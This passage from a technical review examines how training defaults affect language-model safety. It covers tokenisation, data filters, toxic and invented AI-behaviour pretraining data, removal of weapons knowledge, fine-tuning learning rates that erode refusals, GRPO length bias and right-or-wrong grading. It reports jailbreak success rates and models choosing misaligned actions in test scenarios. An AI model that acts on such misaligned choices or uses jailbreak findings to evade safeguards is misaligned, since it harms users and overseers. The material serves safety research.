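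*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 of them were more vulnerable in English than in any other language tested. In xAI's Grok models, jailbreak prompts succeeded 22 percent of the time in English but only 12 percent in Bengali, a language that GPT-2's rule splits heavily. Grok's tokeniser may not use that rule, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that splitting makes models less safe.

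Some large gaps in compliance between languages appear where GPT-2's rule makes no additional cuts. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters complied with 4.9 percent of harmful requests in English, 25 percent in Belarusian, 88 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik normally use Cyrillic, and the rule leaves Cyrillic words whole. Something other than the rule must explain most of that gap, and a vocabulary with few Tajik or Bashkir words could be part of it.

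Smaller studies don't settle the matter. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that a Llama 3.1 model answered 8 of 75 prompts (10.7 percent) unsafely in Bengali, which the rule cuts, and the same number in Swahili, which it doesn't. With so few prompts, the true rate for either language could be anywhere from about 5 to 20 percent. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests that severe splitting distorts its measurements in African languages, but doesn't test this.

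*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in 12 South Asian languages, rules out missing characters as the cause of unsafe behaviour. Its check used two multilingual tokenisers that were not those of the chat models it tested, and they produced only 1.3 to 1.5 tokens per word. A tokeniser can recognise every character and still split a word into six pieces, so the check provides little evidence about how the tested models split words.

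None of these studies changed only the tokeniser and then measured refusals, so the effect of poor splitting on safety remains a suspicion. Researchers could test it directly by pretraining several models with each of the matched Nepali tokenisers, giving every model the same safety training, and measuring refusals in Nepali. The models with GPT-2's rule would need a second set of runs on the same amount of text as the others, because they would otherwise be trained on less Nepali and might be less safe for that reason alone.

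## Re-testing data filters

Data filters determine which text a model is trained on. In the 150-model study, the choice of training data accounted for about half of the variation in how often models failed on jailbreaks. Teams can also easily inherit filters, because a downloaded collection of cleaned text reflects every rule used to clean it.

### From web pages to training text

Most large collections of training text start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline usually extracts the main text from each page, identifies its language, applies rules about its form and then removes near-duplicates. Some newer pipelines add a learned quality score, and some include a list of banned words among the rules.

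Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, built an English collection of 2 trillion tokens at the Chinese company Meituan, and counted the documents left along the way:

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw documents | 184.9 billion |
| Remove exact copies | 41.4 billion |
| Remove blocked web addresses (spam and adult sites) | 39.1 billion |
| Apply rules about form | 34.2 billion |
| Apply learned scores for writing, coherence, completeness and safety | 23.2 billion |
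| Remove pages with nearly the same wording | 8.0 billion |
| Remove pages with nearly the same meaning | 6.4 billion |

About 3.5 percent of the documents remain, and the final collection is a weighted sample of those. Each step depends on a number that somebody chose. CuraWeb keeps a page if a classifier gives it more than a 50 percent probability of being in English, while C4, an older collection, required 99 percent.

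To find near-duplicates, a pipeline usually compares short sequences of words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sequences in two pages, their similarity is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

and the pipeline treats pages above some threshold as copies. This misses pages that follow one template with different details, such as salary calculators for each US state, so CuraWeb also compares pages by meaning. That method makes many mistakes. Even among pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more, 37.5 percent of the matches were false. Li, Zhou and colleagues therefore gave each match between 2 and 8 points and removed a page only when its matches added up to 10, which cut the false matches in that band to 28 percent.

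Removing duplicates can also serve safety. The developers of Beam, a model released in November 2026, removed duplicates to reduce how much it memorises, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### The C4 word list

Google researchers built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Most of its filtering rules concern form, such as those that drop lines that don't end in closing punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. One rule concerns content and removes any page that contains any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

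*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the list was originally used to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Wrongly blocking a word there does little harm because the user can type the rest of it, but in a training pipeline the same mistake removes a whole page from the data.

Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the list and compared the two versions. The list had reduced the collection from 395 million to 365 million documents, a loss of about 8 percent, but from 198 billion to 156 billion tokens, a loss of 21 percent. The removed pages were therefore about three times as long as the rest. This is what one would expect from a rule that needs only one match. If each word has a probability $p$ of being on the list, a page of $n$ words is removed with probability

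$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With one listed word in 10,000, that is 4 percent for a page of 400 words and 33 percent for a page of 4,000.

The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

The filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages with the words "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex relationships, including marriage.

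**Dialect.** The list removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets assigned the dialect labels, so it may have mislabeled many web pages.

However, the list is not the main reason C4 has so little African American English. The dialect makes up 0.07 percent of the finished collection, and putting back everything the list removed would raise its share only to about 0.11 percent. The rest of the shortage must come from Common Crawl itself, the other rules, or the way the dialect model labels web pages.

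Dodge and colleagues advise against word lists and expect models trained on data filtered this way to do worse on text from and about the affected groups, but they did not train models with and without the list to check. The evidence against the list comes only from counting pages, so as a training setting it provisionally belongs under *never tested*. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) still describes simple filters of this type, for profanity and particular web addresses, as the usual practice.

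### The Gopher rules

DeepMind wrote a set of rules about form for its 2021 model Gopher, and FineWeb and other public collections reused them. Li, Zhou and colleagues checked each rule against a sample of pages that models and people had labelled. They dropped five rules, including limits on bullet points and ellipses, and relaxed three others:

| Rule | Inherited threshold | CuraWeb's threshold |
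|---|---|---|
| Length | More than 50 words | More than 25 words |
| Symbols per word | At most 0.10 | At most 0.38 |
| Alphabetic ratio | At least 0.80 | At least 0.26 |

The alphabetic rule is meant to catch garbled pages, but it also catches pages full of equations. CuraWeb lets pages on mathematics, science and code skip all the rules and go straight to the learned scores.

Under the new rules, 87.3 percent of documents passed this step, compared with 32.6 percent under the traditional ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues take the gap as proof that the traditional rules discard too much useful text.

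The gap may partly reflect a change in the rule itself. Gopher's version required 80 percent of the *words* to contain at least one letter, which almost any English prose satisfies. CuraWeb's name for the rule, alphabetic_char_ratio, suggests a share of *characters*. In "The cat sat on the mat." every word contains a letter, but only 17 of the 23 characters, or 74 percent, are letters if spaces and the full stop count. The sentence passes Gopher's rule but would fail a character rule with the same threshold. An auditor should therefore check in the code what an inherited threshold applies to.

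The learned scores then removed 11 billion of the 34.2 billion documents that had passed the new rules. When Li, Zhou and colleagues compared their full filtering with rules alone, the trained models performed about equally well, but the full version kept roughly twice as much data. Keeping more data helps a developer who is running out of text, but it doesn't make a model better for the same amount of training.

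The whole pipeline did produce better models. After training on 200 billion tokens, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 48.07 percent on ten benchmarks, compared with 46.25 percent for the best rival collection, DCLM. That lead of 1.82 points grew to 1.95 after a trillion tokens. Nearly nine-tenths of the 1.82 points came from three tests of knowledge and school mathematics. Removing duplicates by meaning and choosing which pages to sample both contributed measurably, so the new thresholds don't account for all of the 1.82 points.

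For technical text, the old thresholds provisionally belong under *contradicted by later tests*, based on results from one team and one model size. None of the ten benchmarks measured safety-relevant behaviour.

Rules about form can also miss false content, a weakness that matters more for safety. Some website owners now run software that feeds deliberately wrong text and code to AI companies' crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found defects in 66.5 percent of the code samples from one such service, yet 93.6 percent of the samples passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0 percent of real code. Another kind of tool traps crawlers in endless generated pages. Adding a full stop to each paragraph of this generated text raised the share that passed from 16.4 to 91.9 percent. At least one such page is already in FineWeb.

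### What harm filters catch

Many developers have moved from word lists to classifiers that score text for toxicity. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compared two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality classifiers as filters on samples from Common Crawl. The study used only text that mentioned a person listed in Wikidata, a public database, to count whose mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" in the table covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

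| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| FastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality, modelled on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
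| Quality, modelled on pages shared on Reddit | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The harm filters mostly removed women more often than men. A developer may want some of those removals, since the occupation the filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor.

The filters also differ in what they flag as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. C4's list mainly caught words about sex, while the HateBase list caught words about race, along with harmless phrases such as "married to". So a developer who picks a filter also picks a definition of harm, perhaps without noticing.

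Quality classifiers are no substitute for harm filters. The classifier modelled on Wikipedia removed 15 percent of all sentences but only about 10 percent of those the harm filters had flagged. (Stranisci and Hardmeier give the share of flagged sentences it kept as 90.5 percent in one place and 93.5 percent in another.) The other quality classifier removed 45 percent of all sentences and 31 percent of the flagged ones. Flagged sentences therefore made up a larger share of the text after quality filtering than before, by about a quarter with the second classifier.

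A newer classifier can be wrong about most of the documents it puts in its worst category. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* checked 975 documents that its safety classifier had rated severe. Only 2.7 percent were severe, and 61 percent were harmless, including source code, spam and chemical safety data sheets.

Outsiders can rarely make such checks on commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no mention of filtering for harm in those for ten model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI called the large companies "incredibly secretive" about this stage of training.

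### Toxic text and later detoxification

These filters all assume that removing bad text from the training data makes a model behave better. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding bad text instead. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 at about 20 billion tokens and raised the proportion of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 points. They trained each version twice with different seeds.

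Their reason for expecting a benefit involves how networks store concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so some concepts share a direction. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is

$$E_i=\max_{j\ne i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

An entanglement value near 1 means that the network can hardly change one concept without changing another. In a tiny test network, a rare pattern was highly entangled, but became less so as the researchers added more examples of it. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen little toxic text can't suppress toxicity without also changing other concepts.

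The researchers then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxicity direction while it writes. The scores below are for prompts from a test called ToxiGen, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Treatment | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
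| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the one without it before treatment, as common sense suggests, but less toxic after every treatment. The gain was under 2 points with ordinary fine-tuning and large with DPO and steering. Weak steering achieved this while raising the loss only slightly, from 2.62 to 2.65, but strong steering did a lot of damage, raising it to 3.23. Increasing the share of 4chan text beyond about 10 percent made steering less effective.

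The evidence on jailbreaks is much weaker. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 46 percent of 200 harmful requests against the C4 model and 38.5 percent against the other model. A difference that size could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also doesn't show that developers should drop C4's word list. Both models trained on C4 data that the list had already filtered, and 4chan is a concentrated source of abuse, unlike the medical and legal pages that the list removed.

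*No Safe Dose* (2026) found that removing more unsafe material from the training data of image-generating models led to fewer unsafe images, which agrees with the first row of the table. But later fine-tuning on pictures that all four judges rated entirely safe raised the unsafe rate in every version, undoing some of the benefit of filtering.

### Text about how AI behaves

The web has many stories and papers about AI systems that deceive people or resist control. A model trained on them might learn to predict that an AI assistant behaves that way, and then act accordingly. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary web data. For another, a word-based filter removed 9.3 percent of the pretraining documents, including most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on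 ordinary data plus about 1 percent of invented documents, in which AI systems facing a high-stakes choice behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The researchers had written the invented documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios, drawn from articles. They held back the other 1,503, from a textbook, to see whether the effect would spread. The figures are the rates at which each model chose the misaligned action before post-training:

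| Training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text helped, but adding good examples helped far more. After identical post-training, and with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, while the model trained with good examples chose it 9 percent of the time. Combining filtering with good examples gave about the same result as good examples alone.

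After post-training, the model with bad examples in its training data was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily correct behavior the model has learned to represent, which is the explanation Li, Chen and colleagues gave for toxicity. Timing also matters, because some versions given the bad examples late in training remained more misaligned.

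Adding good examples lowered average ability by 2 to 4 points. The examples also worked when the researchers added them only in the last 1 percent of training. After post-training, and without the special prompt, those models chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for models trained on the examples throughout.

Each kind of data had only one training run, and the error bars cover changes in the wording of the prompts but not in the seed. The fall from 45 to 9 percent is too large to be due to the seed, but the rise from 45 to 51 percent could be. A model would also score 50 percent by guessing.

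In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same invented documents on a much more capable model, about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 good documents, another on 230,000 bad ones, and gave a third copy neither set. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and similar tasks, with no safety training.

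On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the three copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On seven tests of conversation, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the untouched copy. On the one about concern for human well-being, the copy trained on bad documents did best. On tests where the model worked as an agent, the averages did not differ significantly.

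OpenAI's result seriously limits the claim that good examples help, because the benefit faded as the tests became more realistic. It does not refute the claim, because OpenAI used 340 million tokens of only one kind of document, added them only after pretraining, and followed them with a great deal of reinforcement learning. OpenAI also did not test filtering, so the evidence that removing AI discussion helps still comes from a single training run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

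### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has its best safety record when it is used to keep specific knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They first flagged documents with at least two matches to a list of about 6,000 technical terms, roughly 8 percent of the total. A classifier could then judge those documents more carefully. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the total computation.

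This filter also uses a word list, but a classifier can then keep harmless pages that the list flags. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged page.

The researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. They measured knowledge with a public test of related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46 percent, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the version of the test where a model scores each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not visibly reduce their general abilities.

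The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of the relevant science for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected only by post-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the leading post-training methods but left the filtered models unchanged.

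The filtered models still made good use of a passage containing the answer when it was in the prompt, so a search tool could give them the knowledge that filtering had kept out. Adding a post-training defence blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a passage in the prompt.

Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with its own data and models. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance, with no significant loss on other tests. This is independent support, but the effect was modest and the model didn't know much to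 begin with.

Their results also suggest that testing filters on invented documents can mislead developers. The classifier that did best on such documents took too much compute to run on everything, so the team used it to double-check one that needed less. The combination did not reduce dangerous knowledge at all. The team suspects that real web pages differ too much from the invented documents.

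### Why all of these results can hold

Filtering can keep dangerous biology out of a model, but filtering toxic text can make a model harder to detoxify. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the first filter targets knowledge and the second targets a tendency. Technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model that never reads them can't easily work out the missing facts from everything else. A tendency such as rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, requires no special facts. A model can put an insult together from ordinary words and learn from novels that people insult one another.

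Removing the worst examples of bad conduct from the training data therefore leaves the model's ability to behave badly mostly in place. It may also remove what the model needs to recognise such conduct, and training can't easily steer a model away from something the model can't identify. Li, Chen and colleagues' models got steadily better at detecting toxic text as the share of 4chan text in their training data increased.

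Adding good examples works differently, because it shows the model what to do. Tice and colleagues point out that their good documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. Their filtered model had seen almost no examples, good or bad, of an AI facing such a choice.

| Intervention | Largest models tested | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing knowledge | 6.9 billion parameters, plus Anthropic's models of undisclosed size | Less dangerous knowledge, hard to restore by fine-tuning | Fails if the information is in the prompt |
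| Removing examples of bad conduct | 1 billion (toxic text), 6.9 billion (AI discussion) | Better conduct before post-training | Toxicity is harder to remove later |
| Adding good examples | 6.9 billion, then a model the size of o4-mini | Large gain on matching scenarios | Little or no gain in realistic tests |

The explanation fits the evidence, but O'Brien and colleagues offer it as speculation, and no experiment has tested all three interventions on the same models. The distinction between knowledge and conduct is also not always clear. For example, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer might filter out text about how people monitor and test AI systems, to keep a model from using that knowledge to scheme.

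A direct test could combine two of the interventions by training models with and without examples of bad conduct, and with and without examples of good conduct, then measuring their behaviour before and after the same safety training. Eight pretraining runs for each of the four combinations would take about 25,000 chip-hours for models with 1 billion parameters, assuming the same compute per run as in the 150-model study. That is about a quarter more than the 20,000 chip-hours Tice and colleagues used for each of their larger models.

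## Checking fine-tuning, reward and grading defaults

Defaults that apply after pretraining take much less compute to test than data filters or network parts. One of the larger studies below used about 3,000 chip-hours in total, roughly as many as four pretraining runs in the 150-model study. These defaults also directly affect safety-relevant behaviour, because a model learns to refuse harmful requests during post-training and can unlearn this in later fine-tuning.

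### Fine-tuning learning rates

Many companies take a released chat model and fine-tune it on their own examples, usually with AdamW and a learning rate from an official guide or a public script. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that this can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over each of three public datasets, with the officially recommended learning rate of 0.00002 and batch size of 128. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5. The table shows how many answers got the worst score:

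| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

OpenAI's service let customers choose only the number of passes over the training data, so they could not have tried a lower learning rate. With Llama, raising the rate to 0.00005 and using smaller batches generally made the damage to safety worse. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that most researchers nevertheless used one fixed setting and ran it once.

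Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor settings cause much of the damage. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of passes and gradient accumulation (adding up several batches before each step). For Llama 2 trained on Dolly, the best combination cut unsafe answers from 15.96 to 4.62 percent. The model's score for following instructions rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10, so it had not become safer by learning less. Other models and tests gave a more mixed picture:

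| Model | Settings | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | Standard | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5 |
| Llama 2, 7B | Tuned | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | Standard | 63.5% | 83.1% | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | Tuned | 13.3% | 66.7% | 80.0 |
| Phi-3, 3B | Standard | 49.0% | 80.0% | 82.9 |
| Phi-3, 3B | Tuned | 18.3% | 65.7% | 77.6 |

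Tuning helped much less against jailbreaks. All three models also did worse on harmless prompts, so some of the improvement may be general caution.

Kim and colleagues got unsafe answers below 3 percent with their own method, which keeps a running average of the weights:

$$\bar\theta_t=\eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

The paper says that averaging the weights preserves safety knowledge from the original model. But with $\eta=0.25$, the best value it reports, the original weights make up less than a millionth of the average after ten steps. The printed formula therefore can't explain the result, and an auditor should read the code before copying the method.

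**A copied rate and a wrong conclusion.** Several recent papers reported that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, causes far more forgetting than reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own answers. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated some of those experiments with other settings. In the clearest case, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters learned to answer general-knowledge questions. The last column averages five older abilities, two of which are refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks:

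| Method | Learning rate | Batch size | New task | Older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, settings from the earlier study's script | 0.00005 | 128 | +9.3 points | −33.0 points |
| Supervised, new settings | 0.00001 | 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.000005 | 32 | +12.0 | −1.2 |

As in the optimiser comparisons, most of the gap came from a badly tuned baseline. When Joshi and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on two tasks, new settings narrowed the gap in forgetting but did not close it.

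The two studies seem to disagree about batch size, since Kim and colleagues found large batches safer and Joshi and colleagues recommend small ones. For a fixed number of passes over the data, a smaller batch means more steps, so the weights can move further at the same learning rate. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding. But Joshi and colleagues also lowered the learning rate. Because the learning rate roughly caps the size of each AdamW step, the furthest the weights can move is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. By that measure, the new settings allowed 1.6 times as much movement as the old ones, yet caused no forgetting. The size of each step therefore seems to matter more than how far the weights can move in total.

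The direction in which the weights move may matter too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters as it trained on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples. The weights kept drifting towards those of a copy trained to give harmful answers. The safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the early, fast drift, then dropped below 1 after the drift slowed. If this pattern is common, a model can pass a safety check early in fine-tuning and largely stop refusing harmful requests soon afterwards.

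**Safety at equal capability.** A low learning rate can look safe only because the model has learned little. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that lowering the rate reduced forgetting but left accuracy on the new task uncompetitive. The paper's schedule, which takes smaller steps when the loss is high, reduced forgetting by 93 percent with competitive accuracy. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002 on three models and seven tasks. The higher rate usually gave better accuracy and weaker safety, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy would tend to pick the less safe model.

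Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should set a capability goal first and compare safety at that level. Their tests of SafeLoRA, a method that pulls fine-tuned weights back towards a safety-trained direction, show why. These are the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on school mathematics:

| Version | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
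| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The safest SafeLoRA version had learned little mathematics, so the fair comparison is between ordinary fine-tuning and the most accurate SafeLoRA version. SafeLoRA did better in that comparison. On science questions, however, its most accurate version was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning (69.9 against 74.1 percent) and more harmful (6.7 against 3.6 percent).

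Joshi and colleagues chose their settings by adding the gain on the new task to the average change in nine older abilities. That average can hide a loss of safety. After a Qwen2.5 model learned chemistry, the average fell by only 1.4 points, but its score for handling jailbreaks fell from 21.5 to 18.0. After training on bar exam questions, the jailbreak score was 10.7 and the score for refusing harmful requests had fallen from 77.2 to 65.2, even with the best settings by this rule. An auditor can give safety its own limit instead:

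$$\max_{\lambda}\ \Delta_{\text{task}}(\lambda)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{safety loss}(\lambda)\le\epsilon$$

Here $\lambda$ stands for the settings and $\epsilon$ for the largest acceptable loss. The search need not take much compute. For three tasks, Joshi and colleagues made the same choices using three older abilities (general knowledge, mathematics and refusals) as using all nine.

The learning rate only partly explains why fine-tuning makes models less safe. Kim and colleagues found that 18.5 percent of answers were unsafe after fine-tuning on Alpaca, but almost none were after fine-tuning on ORCA, another harmless dataset. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) suggests one reason. It rewrote harmless requests in four versions, which the model refused 6, 18, 49 and 88 percent of the time before fine-tuning. Training on helpful answers to the versions it had refused most often damaged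 safety the most, probably because it taught the model to comply where it would have refused.

A learning rate from a guide or script belongs under *tested once elsewhere*, because the best value depends on the model, data and batch size. The evidence that the learning rate affects safety is stronger than the evidence for any pretraining setting except the data, because several teams changed the rate and measured refusals.

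### Dividing by length in GRPO

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 and many developers use to train reasoning. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one question, and a checker gives each a reward $R_i$, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group to get an advantage:

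$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training then adjusts the model to maximise

$$J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer, and the clipping limits how much one update can change it.

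Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to the factor $1/|o_i|$. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1:

| Wrong answer | Weight on each token in GRPO | Weight without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.01 | −1 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −1 |

GRPO divides each answer's contribution to the loss by its length, so when a wrong answer is ten times as long, each of its tokens is discouraged only a tenth as much. In effect, a wrong answer of $n$ tokens scores $-1/n$, so a model that can't solve a problem can improve its score by writing more. Among right answers, the division favours short ones.

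Dividing by the standard deviation causes a second distortion by giving more weight to very easy and very hard questions. The standard deviation is 0.33 when one answer in eight is right and 0.5 when four are, so the harder question gets about 1.5 times the weight.

The length division is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found it in several popular programs for PPO, an earlier method whose published formula does not contain it. They suspect that it came from pretraining code, which packs text into passages of equal length. Dividing by length does no harm there because the length is constant, but lengths vary in PPO training.

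Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, leaves out both divisions. It stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer and kept accuracy about the same. Two other studies link GRPO with answer length. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), wrong answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter model tended to be much longer than right ones under GRPO's averaging. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong answers gave longer outputs than training only on right ones. But hard questions may call for longer answers anyway, so a difference in length between right and wrong answers is weak evidence by itself.

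Papers disagree about the size of the effect. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is small in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a related method. In *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), the corrected version led to the same conclusions about performance as the original. DAPO, another variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight. *λ-GRPO* (2025) says such fixes only partly reduce the bias towards length.

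The division belongs under *contradicted by later tests* for length, but not for accuracy. These studies found an effect on length and cost, but none measured refusals, truthfulness or misaligned choices. The division could plausibly affect safety if a developer uses GRPO to teach refusals. Suppose a correct refusal has 20 tokens and a harmful answer has 800. With advantages of 1 and −1, each token gets a weight of 0.05 in the refusal and −0.00125 in the harmful answer. Training would strongly encourage that short refusal and only weakly discourage the wording of the harmful answer. Long, helpful answers to harmless requests would also get little encouragement, which might lead to too many refusals. An auditor could test this by running the same safety training with and without the division.

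### Right-or-wrong grading

Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this teaches models to guess, much as a school exam with no penalty for mistakes teaches students to guess.

If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever $p$ is above zero. If each wrong answer costs $c$ points, a guess is worth

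$$p-c\,(1-p)$$

which is positive only when $p>c/(1+c)$. For a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right, the penalty makes a large difference:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score of the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | +0.3 |
| 1 | Above 50% | −0.4 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −1.8 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −6.0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in a test's instructions, so that a model can decide when to answer.

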